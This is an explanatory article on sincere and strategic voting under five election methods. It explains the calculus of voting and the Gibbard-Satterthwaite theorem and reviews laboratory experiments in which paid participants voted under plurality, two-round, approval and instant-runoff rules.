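# Sincere and strategic voting: what experiments and elections show about how people fill in ballots

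## What makes a ballot sincere or strategic

Strategic voting means choosing a ballot for its likely effect on who wins. Sincere voting means filling in a ballot that agrees with one's order of preference among the candidates. The distinction begins to matter when a third candidate stands, because with only two, a voter can do no better than vote for the one she prefers.

Much of the theory of elections assumes that each voter casts whatever ballot maximises her expected benefit. Campaigners for new voting methods often assume nearly the opposite. FairVote, an American group that wants voters to rank candidates, promises that under its method "voters can sincerely rank candidates in order of preference". *How Do People Vote Under Instant Runoff Voting* (Dellis and Kröger, 2024) quotes this promise and then tests the idea in the laboratory. Both assumptions are about how people actually vote,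 so experiments and election records can provide evidence for or against them.

In 1970 James Buckley, a conservative, won a New York seat in the United States Senate with 39 percent of the vote. Two candidates to his left, Richard Ottinger and Charles Goodell, took 37 and 24 percent. Brams and Fishburn (1978), in *Approval Voting*, think it almost certain that a majority preferred either of these two to Buckley. If they are right, many Goodell supporters helped to elect the candidate they liked least by voting for their favorite. Ottinger would have won if roughly one in ten Goodell voters had switched to him.

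### Five ways to vote

Under plurality voting, the method New York used, each voter names one candidate and the candidate with the most votes wins. Two-round voting starts with the same ballot, then holds a second vote between the two leading candidates. In many countries, a candidate who gets a majority in the first round wins without a second vote. Under approval voting, each voter approves any number of candidates, and the candidate with the most approvals wins.

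The other two methods use rankings. In instant-runoff voting, which Americans often call ranked-choice voting, a candidate who comes first on a majority of ballots wins. If no one does, officials eliminate the candidate with the fewest first places, pass those ballots to their next choice, and repeat until someone has a majority. The Borda count, named after the eighteenth-century Frenchman Jean-Charles de Borda, gives a candidate one point for every candidate ranked lower on each ballot. With three candidates, a ballot gives two points to the first choice, one to the second and none to the third.

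### Sincere, insincere and strategic ballots

A sincere ballot never places a less preferred candidate above a more preferred one. Under plurality that means a vote for the voter's favourite, and under a ranked method it means her true ranking. An insincere ballot contradicts her true order for any reason, such as calculation or misreading the instructions. A strategic ballot maximises her expected benefit given her beliefs about the other votes. When she knows the other votes for certain, researchers often call it the optimal ballot.

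*Barriers to Manipulation in Voting* (Conitzer and Walsh, 2016) gives about the smallest possible example of strategic voting. Three people vote by plurality among a, b and c, with ties broken alphabetically. The third voter knows that one of the others will vote for a and the other for b. She prefers c to b and b to a. If she votes for c, the three candidates tie and a, her last choice, wins. If she votes for b, then b wins. Her strategic ballot is insincere, and this kind of insincere vote, for a less preferred candidate who has a better chance, is called compromising.

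If the same voter instead ranks b first, then c, then a, voting for b is still her best move, and it is also a vote for her favourite. Her ballot is both sincere and strategic, and nobody who saw only the ballot could tell whether she had worked anything out. This overlap causes a good deal of trouble in the research, partly because writers use different terms. Dellis and Kröger count any best response as strategic, sincere or not, which is the usage here. Conitzer and Walsh reserve their term, "manipulation", for misreported preferences. When a study reports that some percentage of voters "voted strategically", readers need to check whether the author counted all best responses or only misreported preferences.

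Approval voting also complicates the word "sincere". The political scientist Steven Brams proposed in 1982 that an approval voter is sincere if, whenever she approves a candidate, she also approves everyone she likes better. Brams and Sanver (2005), in *Critical Strategies Under Approval Voting*, call this a ballot without "holes". A voter who ranks four candidates a, b, c, d has three sincere ballots: a alone, a and b, or a, b and c. (She could also approve all four, but that has the same effect as not voting.) The definition doesn't determine how many candidates she should approve.

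Under approval voting, where voters draw the line between candidates they approve and those they don't can decide the election. Brams and Sanver give an example with seven voters. Three rank the candidates a, b, c, d, two rank them b, c, a, d and two rank them d, b, c, a. If the first group approves only a, the second approves b, c and a, and the third approves only d, then a wins with five approvals to two for each of the others. If instead the first group approves a and b, the second only b, and the third d and b, then b wins with all seven. Every ballot in both elections is sincere, because no voter approves a candidate while leaving out one they prefer. Laslier (2006), in *Strategic approval voting in a large electorate*, recounts that the political scientist Richard Niemi criticized approval voting in 1984 because it "almost begs the voter to think and behave strategically". Brams and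 Sanver consider the freedom to choose where to draw the line a merit, because it lets voters report which candidates they find acceptable, which a ranking cannot show.

Scheuerman, Harman and colleagues (2020), in *Modeling Voters in Multi-Winner Approval Voting*, use a stricter standard of honesty, the "complete" ballot, which approves every candidate with a positive value to the voter. In their example, A is worth 0.4, C 0.2, D 0.01 and B nothing, so the complete ballot is A, C and D. Approving A alone, or A and C, is just as sincere but incomplete. The definition works well in an experiment, where zero means no payment, but a real election has no obvious zero. If one unit is added to every candidate's value, the voter's complete ballot includes everybody, even though her comparisons between candidates are unchanged.

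### The arithmetic of a useful vote

A single vote affects the winner only if it makes or breaks a tie. Such a vote is pivotal. Fairstein, Lauz and colleagues (2019), in *Modeling People's Voting Behavior with Poll Information*, set out the standard formula for plurality, which economists call the calculus of voting. Write u(c) for the value to the voter of candidate c winning, and p(c,d) for the chance that her vote is pivotal between c and a rival d. Then

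expected benefit of voting for c = sum, over every rival d, of p(c,d) × (u(c) − u(d)).

The voter calculates the expected benefit of voting for each candidate and votes for the one with the largest total. Suppose A is worth 10 to her, B 6 and C 0. Because she expects A to trail, she puts her chance of being pivotal at 1 in 10,000 between A and B, the same between A and C, and 10 in 10,000 between B and C.

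| Vote for | A–B race | A–C race | B–C race | Total (÷ 10,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 × 4 = 4 | 1 × 10 = 10 | none | 14 |
| B | 1 × (−4) = −4 | none | 10 × 6 = 60 | 56 |
| C | none | 1 × (−10) = −10 | 10 × (−6) = −60 | −70 |

She should vote for B, because that vote is four times as useful to her as a vote for her favourite. The sums are tiny, since 56 divided by 10,000 is only 0.0056 units.

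The strategic vote depends on the chance of each race and on how strongly the voter prefers each candidate. If the three races are equally likely, at 1 in 10,000 each, A scores 14 and B only 2, so the strategic vote is the sincere one. If the other two chances stay at 1 in 10,000, B overtakes A once the chance of the B–C race passes 3 in 10,000. If the chances are 1, 1 and 10 in 10,000, as in the table, but B is worth 2 instead of 6, A scores 18 and B 12. The voter should then stay with A, even though her order of preference and her beliefs are the same as in the table.

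Under approval voting she can use the same totals, but she decides on each candidate separately and approves anyone with a positive total. With the original numbers she approves A and B, which is a sincere ballot. Weber (1995), in an article also called *Approval Voting*, points out that a voter's favourite always has a positive total and her last choice always a negative one. With three candidates, then, the strategic approval ballot is always sincere, and the voter only has to decide whether to approve the middle candidate. This voter would leave B out if she thought the A–B race more than one and a half times as likely as the B–C race. Marking only one candidate when the ballot allows more is called bullet voting.

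Weber, confusingly, uses "sincerely" in his own sense. He calls a voter sincere when she has no information about the other voters and so treats all close races as equally likely. Such a voter approves every candidate she values above the average, which is only one of the several approval ballots that are sincere in the usual sense.

Under the Borda count, a voter's best ballot can involve burying, which means ranking a strong rival below his true place to hurt his chances. In Weber's example, a voter values three candidates at 10, 5 and 0. She thinks that if the election is close, the chance that the first two are in contention is 0.7, against 0.2 for the first and third and 0.1 for the second and third. Each candidate's total adds up how much she would gain or lose if he won instead of each rival, weighted by these chances. The totals are 5.5, −3.0 and −2.5. She has to give one candidate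 the middle score, and giving it to the one she likes least is safer, so her best ballot ranks her second choice last.

An insincere approval ballot can also be a voter's best choice, but this takes four candidates and an unusual situation. Brams and Fishburn imagine a voter who ranks the candidates a, b, c, d, while everyone else is indifferent between a and b and between c and d. The other votes will tie a with b and c with d, and she expects one pair to finish well ahead but doesn't know which. If she approves a and c, she breaks the tie in favor of the candidate she prefers, whichever pair leads. This ballot is insincere because she approves c but not b, whom she prefers to c. Brams and Sanver consider such cases rare enough to ignore. Laslier proves that in a large electorate, on fairly mild assumptions about errors in recording votes, the strategic approval ballot is sincere.

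These comparisons simplify by holding the pivot chances fixed when the voting method changes, although other voters would change their ballots too. Myerson and Weber (1993), in *A Theory of Voting Equilibria*, account for this by looking for equilibria, in which voters expect certain close races, vote accordingly, and produce an outcome that makes those expectations reasonable. A method may have several equilibria, and a candidate may lose only because everyone believes he cannot win.

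### No method is immune

It would be convenient to have a voting method under which honesty always paid. The philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite proved separately, in 1973 and 1975, that no acceptable one exists. Conitzer and Walsh give the exact statement. Take a voting rule that picks a single winner for every possible combination of rankings, with at least three candidates and no restriction on what voters may prefer. Then at least one of these is true:

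- one fixed voter's favourite wins every time;
- some candidate cannot win, whatever the votes;
- in some situation, a voter can get a result she prefers by misreporting her preferences.

Few people would accept a dictator or a candidate whom no votes could elect, which leaves the third possibility.

The theorem proves only that a voter can sometimes gain by casting an insincere ballot. One voter who could gain this way, under one combination of other votes, is enough to satisfy its third condition. The theorem does not show how often such situations arise, how much the voter stands to gain, or whether she would recognise the opportunity. Two voting methods can both fail the test even if one offers chances to gain in every second election and the other once in a century. Nor is the theorem evidence about how people behave, since voters may or may not find the ballot that would benefit them.

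Voters may have no reason to lie when the theorem's conditions are not met. If the candidates stand along a line from left to right and every voter prefers candidates nearer her favourite on either side, electing the median voter's favourite gives nobody a reason to lie. Drawing one ballot at random and electing its first choice doesn't either, though few electorates would accept it. The theorem as stated above does not directly cover approval ballots, because they are not rankings. Gibbard (1973), in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, derived it from a more general result that does cover them. Only a trivial procedure can guarantee every voter, whatever her preferences, one course of action that is best regardless of what the others do. This is consistent with the three-candidate case, where the approval voter never gains by being insincere, but whether she should approve one candidate or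 two still depends on how the others vote.

### What the calculation asks of a voter

Herbert Simon spent much of his career studying how people choose when calculations like the one above are beyond them. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), he asked for a theory of choice that fits the information and computing capacity people actually have. He called the idea bounded rationality, meaning that people choose purposefully but with limited knowledge, time and ability to calculate. In his 1978 Nobel lecture in economics, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations*, Simon said that people do not know all the alternatives, are uncertain about outside events, and cannot work out all the consequences. So they search for a while and stop at something good enough, which he called satisficing. His 1955 example was a house seller who settles on $15,000 as an acceptable price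 and takes the first offer that reaches it. A voter who approves every candidate she finds acceptable, without considering the polls, is doing something similar. She is following a heuristic, a simple rule that ignores part of the available information.

Simon (1985), in *Human Nature in Politics*, also examined the familiar argument that a rational plurality voter considers only the two leading candidates, and listed its assumptions. The voter must want her vote to help elect someone as high as possible in her ranking, believe that one vote might decide the election, be fairly sure of the candidates' prospects, and not care much about showing publicly that her favourite has support. If she does care about showing support, a vote for a hopeless candidate makes sense. Simon saw nothing irrational in using a vote to express a preference, and observed that a voter can realistically expect to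 change the count by one but seldom to change the winner. This is a serious objection to treating every vote for a trailing candidate as a mistake, because the formula includes only the value of who wins, and some people want something else from a vote.

A voter who does want to affect the result faces several difficulties. She has to know how strongly she prefers each option, not just how she ranks them, because the answer in the worked example depended on whether B was worth 6 or 2. According to Simon, experimenters who tried to measure such values generally found that their subjects' values were inconsistent.

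She also has to guess how others will vote, and the same poll can lead her to different votes depending on how likely she thinks her own vote is to matter. In an example from Fairstein and colleagues, a voter values five candidates at 40, 30, 20, 10 and 0, and a poll gives them 25, 70, 20, 100 and 80 votes, in that order. If she treats the election as 10,000 votes drawn at random in those proportions, only the two leaders have a realistic chance of tying, so she should vote for her fourth choice. If she imagines only eight voters, almost any tie is possible, and she should vote for her second choice.

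A strategic voter must also work out which ballot gives her the best result, given how she expects others to vote. Dellis and Kröger separate this computation from the guessing by showing each participant the votes of computerised voters before she casts her own. Under plurality voting, the computation is then easy because she only has to try each candidate and see who wins. It can be much harder with ranked ballots, since under instant-runoff voting she has to follow each possible ballot through the rounds of elimination.

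Finally, the voter has to mark the ballot correctly. With five candidates, a plurality voter has five possible votes. By Brams and Fishburn's count, an approval voter has 31 choices that differ in effect, and a voter who ranks everyone has 120. A voter who makes a mistake at this stage can cast an insincere ballot without any strategic intent. Dellis and Kröger guard against this by requiring participants to pass a test on the voting method first. A voter can succeed at any one of these steps and fail at another, so a failure to vote optimally does not by itself show which step she failed at.

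### Why returns and surveys are not enough

In the New York race, Ottinger's 37 percent may already include people who preferred Goodell but switched. Neither the vote totals nor the individual ballots can show how many did, because a vote for Ottinger looks the same whether it comes from someone who liked him best or from a worried Goodell supporter.

Surveys help by asking people whom they prefer, but a ranking doesn't show how strongly people hold their preferences or what they believe about close races, and a strategic vote depends on both. Of two people who rank the candidates A, B, C and vote for A, one may have weighed the odds and decided her favourite was worth the risk, while the other never considered another choice. People may also adjust their stated preferences to match the vote they have cast. Even a good estimate of the total number of strategic votes doesn't show who casts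 them. Fairstein and colleagues note that if 20 percent of votes are compromises, a small group may compromise every time, everyone may do so occasionally, or part of the figure may be noise. These possibilities are hard to separate because most voters appear in such data only once.

Experimenters get around much of this with induced preferences. The experimenter tells each participant what she will earn if each candidate wins, perhaps ten dollars for A, six for B and nothing for C, and pays her accordingly. The candidates are usually just letters or colours, so the payments are the main reason to prefer one to another. The experimenter knows the participant's preferences, including their strength, because he chose them. He can also shape her beliefs about how others will vote, by showing her a poll or the actual votes of computerised opponents. He can then work out the optimal ballot and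 compare it with the one she cast. He can repeat the task with new payments to see whether she is consistent. He can also change only the voting method, which no country is likely to do in a real election.

Assigning preferences through payments removes things that matter in real elections. Participants have no lifelong loyalty to a candidate and would feel no shame in deserting one. A participant learns her preferences from a screen, so she doesn't have to work out what she wants and loses most of the motive to express it. The payments are also an imperfect measure of value, since some people dislike risk or care what the other participants earn. Many laboratory electorates are also tiny. When a dozen people vote, each has a real chance of deciding the result, and so has much more reason to calculate than in a national election.

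## Four voting rules tried on the same kind of electorate

*Strategic, sincere, and heuristic voting under four election rules* (Van der Straeten, Laslier and colleagues, 2010) tested whether people vote strategically under every voting method or only where the strategy is easy to work out. Between June 2006 and February 2007, 734 students in Paris, Lille and Montreal took part in 23 classroom sessions, voting for five candidates identified only by letters and positions on a line. The researchers kept the candidates and the spread of preferences fixed and changed the voting method.

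The line ran from 0 to 20. Candidate A stood on the far left at 1, B at 6, C in the centre at 10, D at 14 and E on the far right at 19. Each participant drew a position on the line and could earn 20 euros, or 20 Canadian dollars in Montreal, minus the distance between her position and the winner's. Someone at 11 would earn 19 if C won, 17 for D, 15 for B, 12 for E and 10 for A. Most groups had 21 members, one at each whole number. In six groups of about 63, three people shared each position. Participants knew how the positions were distributed but not who held which one, and they could not talk to each other.

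Each group held four elections in a row under one method. Positions stayed the same, and the experimenters announced every candidate's score after each election. Everyone then drew a new position for the next method. All the groups used both plurality and two-round voting, in varying order. Six groups in Paris went on to use approval voting, and four others used instant-runoff voting, which the article calls the single transferable vote. At the end, the experimenters paid for only one election, drawn at random.

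C is a Condorcet winner, meaning he would beat every other candidate in a two-way majority vote. In a group of 21, he beats B by 12 votes to 8, with the person at 8 indifferent, and he beats D by the same margin. But if everyone votes for the nearest candidate, C is sure of votes only from positions 9, 10 and 11, while each of the others is sure of votes from four positions. The experiment therefore also tests whether each method elects a candidate whom majorities prefer to every rival but whom few voters like best.

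### Four models of the voter

Van der Straeten and colleagues compared the votes with the predictions of four models. In the sincere model, a participant votes for the nearest candidate. In the strategic model, she votes for whichever candidate gives her the highest expected payment, given how the others vote.

The other two models are heuristics in which a participant votes sincerely among the viable candidates, those with a real chance of winning. Under the "top-two" rule, she votes for the nearer of the two candidates with the highest scores, and under the "top-three" rule, for the nearest of the top three. The political scientist Gary Cox had argued that a contest has one more viable candidate than it has places to fill. Plurality has one place to fill and the first round of a two-round election has two, so the researchers expected the top-two rule to fit plurality elections and the top-three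 rule to fit two-round elections.

The strategic model also needs an assumption about how participants expect others to vote. In one version they correctly foresee the other votes in the current election, and in another they expect a repeat of the previous election. The two versions gave broadly similar results, and the percentages below come from the first. The researchers also assumed that each voter in the model sees a small chance that exactly one other person will vote differently from what she expects. Her plurality vote can then matter when the two leaders are up to three votes apart, instead of only when they are within one vote of each other. The added uncertainty raised the share of plurality votes for which the model had a single best answer from 28 to 67 percent.

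The researchers scored each model only on votes where it made a unique prediction. The sincere model, for example, makes no unique prediction for people at 8 and 12, who are halfway between two candidates. This is a sensible way to score a model, but the percentages for different models refer to different sets of votes.

Percentage of votes predicted correctly:

| Election | Sincere | Strategic | Top two | Top three |
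|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality, first | 68.7 | 53.8 | 49.7 | 67.5 |
| Plurality, second | 54.8 | 64.2 | 60.7 | 71.2 |
| Plurality, third | 48.7 | 74.6 | 75.3 | 69.5 |
| Plurality, fourth | 44.7 | 86.7 | 80.1 | 66.8 |
| Plurality, all four | 54.2 | 66.7 | 66.5 | 68.5 |
| Two-round, first | 74.3 | 53.8 | 43.4 | 64.2 |
| Two-round, second | 61.2 | 53.5 | 55.9 | 70.6 |
| Two-round, third | 58.1 | 61.0 | 61.1 | 72.0 |
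| Two-round, fourth | 54.9 | 63.2 | 67.1 | 75.6 |
| Two-round, all four | 62.1 | 57.3 | 56.9 | 70.6 |

### Plurality: deserting in two steps

Under plurality, the sincere model's accuracy fell from 69 percent in the first election to 45 percent in the fourth, while the strategic model's rose from 54 to 87 percent. In each group, votes concentrated on two of the candidates B, C and D, but the pair varied between groups.

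The 87 percent comes from only 263 votes because the leader was often four or more votes ahead by the fourth election, and in those cases the model treats every ballot as equally good. The version in which participants expect a repeat of the previous election correctly predicts 83 percent of 513 votes in the fourth election, so the result does not depend on the smaller sample.

The top-three rule has the best average over the four plurality elections, even though plurality voting should leave only two viable candidates. When B and C lead and D is third, a voter at position 18 earns 19 if E wins, 16 for D, 12 for C and 8 for B. To affect the result, she has to give up both E and D and vote for C. In the early elections, voters in this situation often gave up only E and voted for D, as the top-three rule predicts. By the fourth election many were voting for C, and the top-two rule did better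 than the top-three rule, by 80 percent to 67.

Van der Straeten and colleagues also looked separately at dilemmas, where the strategic and sincere models predicted votes for different candidates. Under plurality, people near the ends of the line, at 0 to 3 and 17 to 20, chose the strategic vote in 392 of 439 dilemmas, or 89 percent, though the published table has 80. Moderates, at 4 to 7 and 13 to 16, did so in 79 of 147, or 54 percent.

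### Two rounds: when to desert a strong favourite

In the second round, participants only had to choose the nearer of two candidates, and they did so 94 percent of the time. This suggests that they understood the payments and took the task seriously. In the first round, though, the strategic model correctly predicted only 57 percent of votes over the four elections, compared with 71 percent for the top-three rule.

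A voter at position 7 illustrates the difficulty. She earns 19 if B wins, 17 if C wins and 13 if D wins, and she thinks A and E have no chance of reaching the second round. If C reaches it, he will beat anyone and she will earn 17. If B faces D, each has ten certain supporters and the person at 10 is indifferent, so the result is a toss-up and she can expect (19 + 13) ÷ 2 = 16. She should therefore vote for C.

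Under plurality, people compromise because their favourite is weak. In a two-round election, this voter should desert B even when he is doing well, because getting him into the second round may also let D win. Moderates followed the strategic recommendation in only 17 of 91 two-round dilemmas (19 percent), and most of these cases involved people at 7 or 13.

The voter at 7 stands to gain very little from voting strategically. Her two prospects differ by one euro, and even that matters only if her vote decides who reaches the second round and the experimenters then draw that election for payment. Under plurality, the payoffs from C and D differ by four euros for a moderate whose favourite trails both. Moderates therefore followed the strategic recommendation less often where the reasoning was harder, but they also had less to gain there, and the experiment cannot separate the two explanations.

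For most other participants, the choice of finalists made no difference to their average earnings. A voter at 3 earns 17 if B wins, 13 if C wins and 9 if D wins. She therefore earns 13 if C reaches the second round, and also 13 on average from a toss-up between B and D. The same holds at every position from 0 to 6 and from 14 to 20, which is two thirds of the electorate. Unless an extreme candidate has a chance, the strategic model makes no prediction for these voters. This helps to explain why it gave a testable prediction for only 574 of the 2,936 first-round votes, while the top-three rule gave one for 2,646. Much of the top-three rule's lead came from votes where the strategic model made no prediction. The top-three rule still describes what people did better, since supporters of A and E moved to the nearest moderate even though the payments gave them no clear reason to.

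Two-round voting can also reward voting for a candidate because he is easy to beat, which political scientists call push-over voting. Suppose D is sure of a place in the second round, and C and A are close for the other. A voter at 14 earns 20 if D wins and 16 if C wins. D would lose to C but beat A, so she should vote for A, at the opposite end of the line. This situation did not come up in the experiment because the extreme candidates never had a chance of reaching the second round. Some observers have claimed on anecdotal evidence that push-over voting occurred in the French presidential election of 2002. *Majority runoff elections* (2015) recounts that André Blais, one of the researchers on the four-rule experiment, looked for it in survey data and found strategic voting but no push-over voting.

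Other analyses of the same sessions give a more favourable picture of voters under two rounds. *Strategic Vote Choice in One-round and Two-round Elections* uses a looser model, in which a participant's support for a candidate depends on how much she would gain if he won and how viable she thinks he is. The model fitted both methods, though viability counted slightly less under two rounds, and the paper concludes that strategic considerations are "almost as important" there as under plurality. An earlier report, *One Round versus Two Round Elections*, also found that participants strongly tended to desert hopeless candidates under both methods. The French political scientist Maurice Duverger had expected more sincere voting in the first round of a two-round election, but these data give little support to that view. The apparent disagreement with the 57 percent comes mostly from the definition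 of "strategic". Participants readily gave up candidates who could not win, but seldom worked out which second-round pairing would suit them best.

### How the top-three habit hurts the centrist

Supporters of two-round voting often argue that it helps candidates like C, who need only reach the second round to win. Van der Straeten, Sauger and colleagues (2012) tested this in *Sorting Out Mechanical and Psychological Effects in Candidate Elections* by reanalysing the 92 elections under each method. C won 49 percent of the plurality elections and came second in another 22 percent, so he would have won 71 percent if the same votes had gone through a two-round count. In the actual two-round elections he won only 58 percent by their calculation (the 2010 article has 54). The two-round count itself gained him 22 percentage points, but he lost 13 of them because people voted differently. The remaining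 gain of nine points is not statistically distinguishable from zero.

C lost those points because of the top-three habit. When B, C and D are all viable, A's supporters move to B and E's supporters move to D, so none of them needs to move as far as C. He stays viable but slips into third place. His chance of winning fell from 67 percent in the first two-round election to 48 percent in the fourth. Under plurality only two candidates stay viable, and if C is one of them, some voters at one end of the line have to settle for him.

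### Approval voting and the leader rule

For approval voting, the researchers took their strategic model from a member of the team, Jean-François Laslier, who named it in *The Leader Rule* (2009). The voter starts with an idea of who is likely to finish first and second. She approves every candidate she prefers to the expected leader and rejects every candidate she likes less. She approves the leader only if she prefers him to the expected runner-up.

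Suppose C leads, B is second, and a voter is at position 15. She earns 19 if D wins, 16 for E, 15 for C, 11 for B and 6 for A. She approves D and E because she prefers them to C, and C because she prefers C to B. If D were second instead of B, she would approve only D and E.

The rule is based on which ties for first place are likely. In his earlier paper, Laslier assumes that each approval has a small, independent chance of going unrecorded. He proves that in a large electorate, if a trailing candidate ties for first, the tie is almost certainly with the expected leader. A tie for first with anyone else would require the leader to fall behind as well, which is far less likely. So when the voter decides whether to approve a trailing candidate, she only needs to compare that candidate with the leader. For the leader, the most likely tie is with the runner-up.

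The voter doesn't need to know how strongly she prefers one candidate to another, as she would in the usual calculation of expected benefit, because one race is so much more likely than the rest that it alone settles each decision. She only has to draw a line in her own ranking, just above or just below the leader, which keeps her ballot sincere.

The rule correctly predicted 2,082 of 2,386 decisions to approve or not, or 87.3 percent. It predicted somewhat too many approvals. Participants gave 773 of the 972 approvals it predicted, plus 105 it did not. Predicting no approvals at all would have been right 63 percent of the time, because most decisions were rejections. The rule clearly improves on that, though by less than 87 percent may suggest.

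Almost all the approval ballots were close to sincere. Among 5,040 pairs of candidates, the researchers found 78 violations of sincerity, or about 1.5 percent. This does not mean that sincerity predicts ballots with 98.5 percent accuracy, because most voters had six sincere ballots to choose from, counting the empty and the full one, and a pair with two approvals or two rejections cannot violate sincerity.

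C won 19 of the 24 approval elections (79 percent), including all twelve of the third and fourth elections. B won the other five. The leader rule explains this drift towards C. If B leads a group of 21 and C is second, the twelve people who prefer C to B approve him under the rule, while ten approve D and eight approve B, so C takes the lead. He then keeps it because at least twelve people still approve him and no other candidate gets more than nine approvals. Laslier proves more generally that in a large electorate, if everyone follows the rule and the election settles into an equilibrium without ties, the winner is a Condorcet winner.

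### Instant-runoff voting: sincere rankings, no centrist

In the instant-runoff elections, voters were asked to rank all five candidates. Van der Straeten and colleagues checked whether each ballot ranked each pair of candidates sincerely. About 91 percent of the pairs were ranked sincerely overall, and the share fell from 95.7 percent in the first election to 88.5 percent in the fourth.

The article makes a small error in giving 2,986 as the total number of pairs. With 300 insincere pairs, that total would make 10 percent insincere, not the 9 percent the article reports. The percentages fit if 2,986 is the number of sincere pairs and the total is 3,286. That total is also consistent with the design. A group of 21 has 206 pairs in which the voter is not indifferent, so sixteen elections produce 3,296, and one missing ballot would remove ten, leaving 3,286.

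A high share of sincere pairs does not necessarily mean a high share of sincere ballots, because swapping two neighbouring candidates makes only one of a ballot's ten pairs insincere. The 300 insincere pairs could have come from 30 completely reversed ballots, which would leave about nine in ten ballots fully sincere, or from 300 different ballots, which would leave only about one in ten. The 91 percent therefore cannot be compared directly with the 45 percent for plurality, which is a share of whole votes.

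C lost all sixteen instant-runoff elections, eleven to B and five to D. This would happen even if every voter ranked the candidates sincerely. Once A and E are out, their votes pass to B and D, who then have at least eight each. C has at most five, so he goes out next if he is still in the race. He therefore never reaches the final two, although he would win a two-way contest.

Approval voting usually elected C and instant-runoff voting never did, although voters filled in both kinds of ballot mostly sincerely. The difference comes largely from how the two methods count votes, combined with this arrangement of candidates, in which C is a centrist between two moderates and starts with few first choices. Other arrangements could produce different results.

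### Does simplicity explain the results?

Van der Straeten and colleagues conclude that people vote strategically when the reasoning is simple, follow a heuristic when it is moderately hard, and vote sincerely when it is too hard to attempt. This fits Simon's account of bounded rationality. The two-round results give it some support, though the problem of stakes qualifies that support, and the evidence from the other two ballots is weaker.

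Nobody calculated what the strategic ballots would have been under instant-runoff voting. The researchers explain that this would have required assumptions about how each participant expected everyone else to rank all five candidates, and the public count revealed only part of those rankings. Without that benchmark, sincere rankings could mean that participants found strategy too hard or that they had nothing to gain from it. A participant could indeed have nothing to gain. Suppose everyone else ranks sincerely and A and E have been eliminated. Even if the participant at 13 ranks C ahead of D, C has at most six votes, while D has at least seven and B at least eight, so C is still eliminated. Dellis and Kröger later provided the benchmark by showing participants the other votes.

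Approval ballots are hard to interpret because very different ways of thinking lead to the same ballot. Van der Straeten and colleagues suspect that any simple heuristic based on viability would have done about as well as the leader rule. Even a rule that ignores viability comes close. In a group of 21 with C leading and B second, if everyone approved her two nearest candidates, the ballots would agree with the leader rule on 92 of its 103 unique predictions, or 89 percent. Participants also may not have been relying on announced scores, because the leader rule was already right 86.7 percent of the time in the first election, before anyone had seen a result, and it hardly improved afterwards.

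The order of the methods may also have affected the results. Approval and instant-runoff voting were used only in Paris and always came third, after eight elections under the other two methods. Familiarity with the method used at home seems to have mattered less. Canadians vote by plurality and the French mostly in two rounds, but the researchers found no statistically significant difference between the sessions in the two countries.

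An earlier experiment, from 1988, gives some reason to doubt that complexity is a general explanation. As Van der Straeten and colleagues acknowledge, Herzberg and Wilson varied the difficulty of strategic voting in committees by lengthening the agenda. They found that strategic behaviour was uncommon, and that its frequency rose and then fell as the task became harder.

The participants also knew far more than most voters do. Bouton, Gallego and colleagues (2019), in *Runoff Elections in the Laboratory*, object that people in such experiments know exactly how preferences are spread across the electorate, which is unrealistic and removes most of the uncertainty about who would win a second round. In their own experiments, with a majority divided between two candidates, they too found that people coordinated about as much under two rounds as under plurality. They judged some of this coordination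 irrational.

Repetition matters at least as much. The participants voted four times in a row with the same candidates, the same preferences and exact results after each election, which no real electorate does. In the first election of each series, which is closer to an ordinary one, the sincere model did best under both plurality and two rounds, though under plurality it beat the top-three rule by only about a point. Van der Straeten and colleagues suggest two more reasons why they saw more insincere voting than surveys usually find. Having five candidates may give people more occasions to desert their favourite, and the payments gave everyone a clear ranking of nearly all the candidates, whereas many real voters may have one favourite and care little about the rest. But a real campaign gives people time to learn who is viable, while these participants were new to everything when they first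 voted.

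## A majority divided between two candidates

Many experiments on how voters learn which candidates are viable use a simpler electorate, in which a majority splits between two similar candidates while a united minority backs a third. Jean-Charles de Borda described this problem in 1770, and such a split may have decided the 1970 New York Senate race.

Forsythe, Rietz and colleagues (1996), in *An Experimental Study of Voting Rules and Polls in Three-Candidate Elections*, modelled an experiment on Borda's example. They put students at the University of Iowa in groups of 14 and paid them according to who won:

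| Voters | Orange wins | Green wins | Blue wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 Orange supporters | $1.60 | $1.20 | $0.30 |
| 4 Green supporters | $1.20 | $1.60 | $0.30 |
| 6 Blue supporters | $0.60 | $0.60 | $1.90 |

Eight of the fourteen voters prefer both Orange and Green to Blue. Blue would therefore lose a two-way vote against either, which makes him a Condorcet loser. But if everyone votes for their favourite under plurality, Blue wins with six votes, while Orange and Green get four each.

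The eight can prevent this by all voting for Orange, who then beats Blue by eight to six. Suppose they expect to do that, and one Green supporter considers voting for Green instead. Orange would then lead Blue by only seven to six, and one more defection would produce a tie. She loses 90 cents if Blue wins instead of Orange. She gains 40 cents if Green wins instead of Orange, but her vote could only bring that about in a close race between those two, which nobody expects. So she stays with Orange. The same argument works with Orange and Green swapped, so all eight voting for Green is also an equilibrium.

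Sincere voting is a third equilibrium, because if one Orange supporter switches to Green on her own, Orange gets three votes, Green five and Blue six, and Blue still wins. The majority voters all want to stop Blue, but each half would prefer that the other switch, and the payments give neither a reason to switch first.

### Polls, past results and the order of names

Forsythe, Myerson and colleagues (1993) studied the same problem under plurality in an earlier paper, *An Experiment on Coordination in Multi-Candidate Elections*. They found that the minority's candidate won significantly less often when there was a poll before the election. The winner was usually whichever majority candidate came first on the ballot. Voters could coordinate on the order of names because everyone could see it and knew that the others could too, even though it was no reason to prefer either candidate. A shared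 history of identical elections also helped the majority settle on one candidate. With polls, the two majority candidates often took turns winning.

The 1996 experiment compared plurality, approval voting and the Borda count. Each group held eight elections in a row and saw the results after each one. In half the sessions, participants also filled in a non-binding poll before every election, using the same kind of ballot, and the experimenters announced the totals. Blue won this percentage of elections, counting a tie as a half or a third of a win:

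| Method | Without polls | With polls |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality | 26 | 20 |
| Approval | 19 | 15 |
| Borda | 10 | 11 |

Plurality did worst in both columns, but the evidence for a real difference is weak. The 288 elections came from only six sessions, one for each cell of the table. If the method made no difference, the two plurality sessions would still be the two worst of the six one time in fifteen.

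The pattern within the plurality elections is clearer. Votes converged on two candidates, as in the five-candidate experiment. The third-placed candidate received an average of 10 percent under plurality, compared with 26 to 30 percent under the other methods. About 37 percent of majority voters' ballots were compromises. The most one would expect is 50 percent, because even when the eight majority voters coordinate perfectly, four of them are voting for their favourite.

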